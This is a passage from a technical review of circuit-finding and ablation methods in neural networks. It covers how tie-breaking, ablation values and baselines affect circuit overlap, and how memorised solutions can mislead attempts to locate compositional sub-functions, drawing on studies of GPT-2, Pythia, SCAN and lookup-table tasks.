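Sheng and Fu also compared circuits across two models, one with all its weights and one with 75% of them set to zero. They ranked each model's 1,024 attention heads by the number of circuit connections passing through them, and compared the top ten. On problems that both models solved, the two sets of heads had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.666, which suggests that the circuits use largely the same heads.

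Many heads had equal scores, however, and the program broke ties by index number. When the researchers broke ties at random instead, with the circuits and scores unchanged, the IoU fell to 0.028. On a second set of problems, which the models nearly solved, the same change lowered it from 0.554 to 0.027.

Suppose, for example, that the same 40 heads tie for first place in both models. A program that breaks ties by lowest index selects the same ten heads both times, for an IoU of 1. Two random selections of ten would share 2.5 heads on average, for an IoU of about 0.14. Neither figure is much evidence about the models, because any top ten leaves out 30 of the tied heads.

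The low figure doesn't prove that the models compute differently either, because heads with the same index in two separately trained networks may do different jobs. To test whether two circuits are alike, a researcher has to compare what their components do, or use only circuits from the same network.

### Several circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits within a single language model, GPT-2. In their main task, a sentence mentions two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to predict the recipient's name. Each circuit is a set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward modules, and they set all connections outside the circuit to zero.

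The search learns a mask as Csordás and colleagues did, using the Gumbel-sigmoid. After it finds a circuit $R$, a second search adds a penalty for choosing the same connections again:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e),$$

where $E$ contains all the connections and $\sigma(l_e)$ is the probability of keeping connection $e$. This gave two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that were both 100% accurate. They share 96 connections, for an IoU of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections.

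The two circuits are not fully independent. Removing the first from the full model leaves 93% of the second in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names. Either the few shared connections are important, or the connections outside both circuits interfere. A circuit that works when everything else is set to zero may therefore not work when only some connections are removed.

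Repeating the search 20 times with a penalty for overlap produced circuits that averaged 99.6% accuracy but had only 11 connections in common. Without the penalty, when the searches differed only in their random starts, the circuits had 20 in common. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches do not converge on one mechanism. But each circuit contains only about 3% of the connections, so 20 random circuits would almost certainly have none in common, and the 11 shared connections achieve over 90% accuracy by themselves. This suggests a small common core with many possible additions.

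Three of these connections form a path from the input through the first feed-forward module and one late attention head to the output. The model is 86.7% accurate with only these three connections. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two reduces it to about 31%. Ablating one connection at a time would therefore have made all three seem unnecessary.

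When the researchers excluded all three connections, they could no longer find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, but they could still find good circuits for each of the two orders in which the names can appear. Whether the core is indispensable therefore depends on whether the two orders count as one task or two. The same problem would arise for "twice" in SCAN, where researchers could search for one circuit that handles both "jump twice" and "jump around left twice", or for a separate circuit for each.

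### Different circuits and different mechanisms

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) interpret similar variation differently in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and a copying task in which the model has to produce D after a sequence such as "A B C D ... A B C". They extracted circuits separately for common and rare words and repeated each extraction three times with new examples, giving 75 circuits.

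In the largest model, circuits from repeated extractions with words of similar frequency had an average IoU of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits for words of different frequency, so differences in frequency added little to the variation between repeats. Only 21% to 27% of the connections in this model's circuits appeared in all three repeats. But across the five models, a circuit from one extraction was almost exactly as accurate on the examples from another extraction as on its own examples.

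Bayat Makou and colleagues found that connections appearing only in the circuit for one frequency range could not do the task alone. When they added these connections to those shared by all circuits, the accuracy gain on words from other frequency ranges was 81% to 97% of the gain on words from the connections' own range. In the four larger models, connections selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. These results suggest that there is one copying mechanism with interchangeable routes, and that each search selects a different subset of them.

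The researchers also checked that their method can detect two real mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. One rule copies from the prompt, and the other uses a memorised table. Ablation had already shown that copying depends on attention heads and the table on feed-forward modules. The average IoU was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

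One of their tests is weaker evidence. They replaced the model's internal state for one word with its state for a word of a different frequency, and the output changed to match the new state at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. This worked best in late layers, where the state probably already contains the answer. The test shows that common and rare words share a format near the output, but not that the model finds the answer the same way for both.

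*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* agree that one extraction doesn't identify a unique set of connections, or circuit, but they disagree mainly about when two circuits count as different mechanisms. For locating sub-functions, the practical test is whether each circuit can perform the task the other was extracted for. Suppose one circuit for "twice" is extracted from "jump twice" and another from "walk twice", and the two overlap little. They could still belong to the same mechanism if each handles both commands, but the case for separate mechanisms is much stronger if each works only with its own verb.

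### What a claim to have located a sub-function should state

Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report what kind of circuit they extracted, how they selected it and broke ties, and which random baseline they used. The other results show how much these details can matter.

A claim about a circuit should state the ablation value used, because that value can change both the circuit and its apparent role. Using one pruning algorithm, Chen and colleagues found circuits that averaged 353 connections when they replaced missing activations with those from altered inputs, and 2,195 when they used zeros. In PCFG SET, the copy circuit found with average activations had little in common with the one found with zeros. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits had a small advantage on their own frequency range when activations from other inputs replaced the missing ones, but the advantage was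 not significant with averages or zeros. However, averages and zeros damaged the larger models so badly that they might have hidden a real difference.

The selection rule includes the training loss, the penalty or threshold, and any arbitrary order in which the algorithm considers components. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which the pruning algorithm visited attention heads, and the resulting circuits shared 174 of 608 connections. With a different method, the lowest overlap (IoU) between circuits from repeated searches was 0.340 when circuits had to match the model's full output distribution, but 0.064 when they only had to favour the correct answer. The masks for PCFG SET use the full distribution, so they may be more stable.

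Researchers should also report what stayed active during the test. Some studies keep every connection that leaves a selected component, including connections the search rejected. In the copying task, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions from 12–62% to 51–99%. A claim about particular connections needs a test that keeps only those connections active.

Whether an overlap is statistically significant can depend on how the chance level is calculated. Sheng and Fu found an IoU of 0.163 between groups of connections in their two models. Selecting groups uniformly at random gave 0.126, significantly lower than the observed overlap (p = 0.04). Random selection that favoured high-scoring groups gave 0.155, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.32). The second baseline is stricter because some groups score highly in many circuits, whatever the task.

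Repeated searches should be distinguished from repeated training. Searching one network several times, with new examples or random starts, shows how consistently the method finds the same circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that they needed two to five extractions per condition to reliably detect the small structural differences in their study. Training several networks shows whether they tend to develop the same solution. The identical prepend masks from PCFG SET are evidence only about repeated searches.

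## How memorised solutions defeat localisation

A search for a sub-function can go wrong even when the network composes, because several circuits may work and the search may return only one of them. If the network has instead memorised its training combinations, it has no reusable sub-function to find, but classifiers, masks and circuits can still score well. The problem is clearest with lookup tables, where we can count what each kind of network has to store.

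### What removing one table should do

With eight tables and eight input strings, a compositional solution stores 8 × 8 = 64 entries and a general procedure for passing one table's result to the next. A memorised solution stores a separate answer for each ordered pair of tables and each input, or up to 64 × 8 = 512 entries.

If a researcher removes the components that store table t1, a compositional network should fail on the 15 ordered pairs that contain t1 and still solve the other 49. The 15 are the eight pairs with t1 first and the seven others with t1 second.

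If the network writes the intermediate result before the final one, its errors should also follow a pattern. Given "t2 t1", it should get only the final string wrong. Given "t1 t2", it should get the intermediate string wrong and then apply t2 correctly to that wrong string.

In a memorised network, the damage has no reason to follow the tables. Suppose that removing some units destroys 120 entries, as many as the 15 pairs contain, and that the losses fall at random:

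| Entries lost | Compositional network | Memorised network |
|---|---|---|
| In the 15 pairs with t1 | 120 of 120 | about 28 of 120 |
| In the other 49 pairs | 0 of 392 | about 92 of 392 |

A researcher can still produce the compositional pattern in a memorised network by choosing the right units. If the network has one unit for each ordered pair, which retrieves that pair's eight answers, then removing the 15 units whose pairs contain t1 breaks exactly those 15 pairs, though the units have nothing in common except that the researcher chose them. The removal test is therefore informative only if the researcher finds the group using some of the pairs and tests it on others. For example, the researcher could find the group using pairs that combine t1 with t2, t3 or t4, and test it on pairs that combine t1 with t5 to t8.

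### How each method misleads

In the one-unit-per-pair network, a diagnostic classifier can predict perfectly whether the first table is t1 by giving a positive weight to eight units. Holding out pairs would reveal the memorisation, because the classifier would not learn to give weight to units for pairs it never saw. Memorisation is harder to detect in a real encoder, because its hidden state usually retains the input words as well. In Baan and colleagues' unguided models, the classifier predicted the current table with 98% accuracy, although the models answered only 22% of held-out compositions correctly.

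Ablating units one at a time creates a different risk, that some units will look selective by chance. Suppose that each of 512 units supports ten randomly chosen entries. About 23% of all entries involve t1, so most units will show no preference for it, but about seven of the 512 will have at least six entries that involve t1. A researcher who ablates every unit and reports only the most selective ones will therefore seem to have found t1 units, even though the network has none.

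A mask trained on pairs of t1 with t2, t3 and t4 can keep the network's stored answers for those pairs. It will then score well on them and fail on "t1 t5". This failure is the correct result for a network that has memorised its answers, but a compositional network can also produce it if mask training settles on a simpler way to handle the training pairs, as may have happened with SCAN.

Circuits have a similar weakness, because faithfulness compares a circuit with the full model, not with the rule. A circuit for "t1 t2" can be perfectly faithful to a model that has memorised its training data, and reproduce even its wrong answers to new inputs. The circuits for "t1 t2" and "t1 t3" will probably overlap, since both must read the same input strings and write the same intermediate results. The overlap could look like a module for t1 even if the model does not use it for "t2 t1".

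### How often training ends in memorisation

The networks that Liška and colleagues trained averaged 19.6% accuracy on held-out items, and only about 2% of the networks exceeded 80%. A network could reach 25% by elimination, without composing anything. Training covers six of the eight inputs to each pair of tables, so two intermediate strings and two final strings remain unused, which leaves four possible answers for each held-out input. Elimination can't explain scores above 80%, and those networks probably used what they had learned about the same tables from other pairs.

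Even these networks did not fully compose. The held-out items were new inputs to familiar pairs, and the networks did not generalise well to pairs withheld entirely from training. Liška and colleagues conclude that the networks treat the code for a pair as a single label rather than as two table names.

*What They Do When in Doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) examines which rule models prefer when the training data allow more than one. The models were trained on 40 primitives, each with its own output symbol, and the modifier "thrice". Training included every primitive alone and up to 36 of them with "thrice". When tested on the remaining primitives with "thrice", a model could follow the compositional rule and write the symbol three times, or ignore "thrice" and write it once, which the researchers call memorisation.

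They measured each preference by description length. After the initial training, they add the held-out answers one at a time, as a given rule would have them, and retrain the model after each one. The description length is the model's total surprise at these answers:

$$L = c - \sum_{t \ge 2} \log p_{t-1}(y_t \mid x_t).$$

Here $p_{t-1}(y_t \mid x_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y_t$ before training on it, and $c$ is a constant that doesn't affect the comparison. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The rule with the smaller total is the one that comes more easily to the model. With 36 combinations in training and four held out, the totals depended heavily on the size of the word embeddings:

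| Model | 16 dimensions: three times | 16 dimensions: once | 256 dimensions: three times | 256 dimensions: once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 42.7 | 38.6 | 2.1 | 23.6 |
| LSTM with attention | 62.3 | 70.9 | 0.9 | 49.4 |
| Convolutional network | 1.4 | 49.9 | 0.2 | 139.5 |
| Transformer | 147.8 | 6.4 | 70.8 | 107.5 |

With small embeddings, the transformer was strongly biased towards ignoring "thrice". With large ones it was biased towards the compositional rule, but only 10% of its runs applied that rule to all the held-out primitives, compared with 85% to 95% for the other models. With only six combinations in training, every model was biased towards ignoring "thrice". In a version with 1,000 primitives, the convolutional network needed about 20 combinations before the surprisal of the compositional rule fell almost to zero, while the LSTM without attention needed more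 than 600.

These results make it risky to generalise about architectures from one configuration. They also concern a narrow kind of memorisation, in which the network ignores "thrice" when given an unfamiliar combination. A network that has stored 36 answers separately could respond to the other four combinations in many different ways.

More recent evidence comes from small decoder-only transformers, which process the input and output as one sequence. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) used six lookup tables, each of which replaces every letter of the alphabet with another. They trained models on 80% of the possible sequences of tables and tested them on the rest. Models that wrote only the final string were 90% to 100% accurate on new strings for familiar sequences, but 0% accurate on new sequences, for every length from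 two to six tables.

Storing the six tables takes 6 × 26 = 156 entries, but the results are what one would expect if the models had learned a separate 26-letter table for each sequence. A model can therefore be nearly perfect on new strings without reusing the six tables. The study didn't examine the models' internals, so the models may have contained some of the tables but been unable to combine them in new ways.

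Models trained to write the intermediate strings as well as the final one were nearly perfect on new sequences. The recurrent networks of Liška and colleagues also wrote intermediate strings but mostly failed, and their results were similar when they wrote only the final string, so intermediate outputs are not enough by themselves. Attention may explain the difference, because it lets a transformer look back at the intermediate string it has written.

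### When a new combination is not a new function

Success on unseen combinations is not always evidence of composition either. Pruthi and colleagues also used six functions on strings, and some sequences of these functions have the same effect. For example, sorting the letters and then returning the most frequent one gives the same result as applying the two functions in the opposite order. A model that has learned one sequence can therefore answer the other without composing anything.

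The researchers grouped sequences that gave the same output on at least 1% of inputs. Models that wrote only final outputs scored 4% when no group appeared in both training and test, and 70% when every test sequence belonged to a group represented in training. Raising the threshold to 95% separated training from test less strictly, and models then scored 84% even when the two shared no groups. Evidently, training on sequences that partly agreed with the test sequences was enough to help.

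SCAN and PCFG SET contain different commands that require the same output. In SCAN, "walk after run" and "run and walk" require the same actions, and in PCFG SET, applying "reverse" twice has the same effect as "copy". A model's success on such commands is weak evidence that it has separate parts for the words involved. The lookup-table task with intermediate outputs largely avoids this problem, because two pairs of tables that give the same final results usually require different intermediate strings.

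Pruthi and colleagues also varied how often each function appeared in each position. They measured the mismatch between training and test as

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{test}}(T_j)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(T_j)\big),$$

where $T_j$ is the function in position $j$, $k$ is the length of the sequence, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Accuracy fell as the mismatch grew, even in models that wrote intermediate strings. A model can therefore apply a function well in the positions where it has often seen it and poorly elsewhere, which suggests that its parts may be tied to positions.

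### Solutions between composing and memorising

A network can reuse a table in some contexts and store it again for others. The result of removing t1 then depends on how far the reuse extends:

| What the network stores | Entries | Pairs that fail without the t1 group |
|---|---|---|
| One set of tables | 64 | 15 |
| One set for each position in a pair | 128 | 8 for either group alone |
| One set for single tables and another for pairs | 128 | 0 or 15, depending on the group |
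| A separate answer for each pair and input | up to 512 | there is no t1 group |

The third row may describe many of the successful networks in the study by Liška and colleagues, who normally trained networks on single tables before adding pairs. When they trained 7,000 networks on pairs alone, 5.55% exceeded 90% on held-out inputs, about seven times the usual share, although more networks fell to the baseline. Liška and colleagues infer that successful networks learn their own versions of the tables from the pairs and make little use of what they learned from single tables. If so, a researcher could use single-table inputs to find the t1 group, remove it and see that the network still solved all 15 pairs. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the network had memorised the pairs.

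A network that treats each pair's code as a single label could have 64 labels, each pointing to two tables in a shared set. Removing t1 from that set would break exactly the 15 pairs that use it, so the sub-function would be present and possible to locate. But the network would have no label for a pair that was missing from training, so it would fail on that pair. A network can therefore fail on new combinations even if it has reusable tables, because it can't yet select them by name.

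Reuse can also vary from one input to the next. Suppose a network applies the two tables to five of the eight inputs to "t1 t2" but stores answers for the other three. Removing t1 should break the five computed answers but might leave the three stored ones intact.

### A removal test with opposite predictions

In an image experiment by Lepori and colleagues, one picture in four breaks a rule about "inside" and "touching". A compositional network would judge "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, whereas a memorised solution would match each picture to a stored template for the whole rule. Lepori and colleagues designed the experiment so that these two kinds of solution predict different results.

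The researchers learned a mask that kept the weights for "inside", then tested the network on two kinds of problem. The odd picture broke only the "inside" condition in one kind and only the "touching" condition in the other.

| Weights in the network | Compositional solution | Stored template |
|---|---|---|
| Only those selected for "inside" | better on "inside" | equal on both |
| All except those selected for "inside" | better on "touching" | equal on both |

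They made this comparison for 16 combinations of network type, task and judgement, some with images and some with English sentences. The difference was statistically significant in all 16 when only the selected weights were kept, and significant at the 5% level in eight when those weights were removed. In the ResNet-50 image networks trained on number and touching, for instance, removal showed a fairly separate part for touching but little sign of one for number. Each combination had only a few trained networks, so some real differences may have gone undetected.

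The second row of the table matters more because a mask can pass the sufficiency test by selecting weights that compute a function the network never used. When Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on networks with random weights, they could still use masks to find weights that handled one judgement and not the other. But removing those weights did not give the compositional result. In ResNet-50, accuracy fell to chance on every task. In BERT-Small, a small language model, the remaining network often did better on the judgement whose weights had been removed.

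For each judgement, the researchers tried up to 24 mask settings on the trained networks and used separate validation data to choose the one with the strongest compositional pattern after removal. They reused these settings for the random networks, which might have produced somewhat more compositional results with their own search. The control therefore probably exaggerates the difference between trained and random networks, though the missing search is unlikely to account for all of it.

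Pretraining made the removal results more consistent in the language models but had no clear effect in the image models. This may be because pretraining exposes a language model to singular and plural words in many contexts, which would favour a general representation of number.

The test is also easier to pass than the one with eight tables. Each network learned only one combined rule, so its "inside" weights might work only alongside "touching". The equivalent for lookup tables would be to train a network on "t1 t2" and find separate parts for the two tables. That would exclude a single stored answer for the pair, but it would not show that "t1 t3" uses the same part for t1.

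### Reconciling the two SCAN findings

The two main studies of SCAN's internals examined different networks and seem to disagree, but their findings could both be true of the same network. When ROLE's sum of word and role vectors replaced the encoder's output, the decoder still got more than 90% of commands right. The masks of Csordás and colleagues suggested that networks use different weights for different combinations.

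Suppose that an encoder represents the pair "ti tj" as

$$h = a_i + b_j,$$

where $a_i$ stands for table $i$ in first position and $b_j$ for table $j$ in second. These 16 vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The decoder has 64 detectors, one for each pair. The detector for "ti tj" switches on when

$$(a_i + b_j)\cdot h > 1.5,$$

and then retrieves the eight answers stored for that pair. For "t1 t2", the correct detector receives 2, detectors that match in one position receive 1, and the others receive 0, so only the correct one switches on.

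The encoding in this network is perfectly compositional, but the decoder has memorised all 512 answers. Editing the encoding still gives the right answer, because subtracting $b_2$ and adding $b_3$ turns off the detector for "t1 t2" and turns on the one for "t1 t3". The edit would fail only if it produced a pair that was missing from training and so had no detector. Soulos and colleagues edited encodings in a network trained on SCAN's random split, where most combinations were familiar, so their successful edits don't show that the decoder applies general rules.

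The encoder could plausibly produce such sums even if the decoder memorises, because summing represents 64 pairs with only 16 vectors and the encoder receives the words one at a time. The clearest evidence for combination-specific weights comes from the decoder's output weights for JUMP. That evidence is open to dispute, but the success of ROLE is not a reason to reject it.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni used description length to compare SCAN's grammar with a rule that answers every command containing "jump" with a single JUMP. On the add-jump split, the outputs of LSTMs and transformers matched each rule on less than 1% of test commands. Yet the grammar had a much shorter description length than the single-JUMP rule. For the transformer, it was 7,300 nats compared with 23,700, and for the LSTM with attention, 9,100 compared with 34,800. The researchers conclude that the models' failure does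 not come from a preference for memorisation.

This conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. The test answers arrived in blocks of 1,024, so after the first block the models had trained on many combinations with "jump". The totals largely reflect how quickly a model extends the grammar to "jump" once it has examples. They suggest that the network already has something useful for the other verbs, but this could be a general rule for "twice" or just an encoding that makes a new verb easy to add.

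### Telling a failed search from an absent sub-function

When a search finds no group for t1, the first thing to check is how the network handles pairs missing from training. None of these pairs should compute the same function as a training pair. If the network gets them right, it must be reusing something, and the search has failed. If it gets them wrong, the question remains open, because a network that represents each pair with a single label may still have reusable tables.

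The next step is to use some of the pairs that contain t1 to find components, remove those components from the full network and test it on the remaining pairs. If the network fails on the other pairs with t1 but still solves the 49 without it, that would be good evidence of a shared part. The errors are a further check, since a network that has lost only t1 should still apply t2 correctly to a wrong intermediate string. Searching separately with t1 in the first and second positions would reveal parts that are tied to a position.

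A negative result is informative only if the method can find a sub-function when there is one. Baan and colleagues' guided models would be a reasonable positive control, because they compose the tables and have the same architecture as the unguided ones. For a negative control, a researcher could assign a random answer to each of the 512 combinations of table pair and input, and train a network on all of them. No set of eight tables could produce those answers, so the network would have to memorise them. If a method finds a t1 group in that network, it is probably detecting the input word.

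The researcher can check for a second copy of t1 by excluding the first group of units found, searching again and then removing both groups together. A search over units may also miss a function that has its own weights or its own direction in the hidden state, so a negative result applies only to the kinds of component searched.

Finally, researchers need to examine individual networks before averaging across them. If only 2% of networks come close to composing, a sample of 50 will contain about one, and averaging could hide its t1 group even if that group is clear in the network itself.
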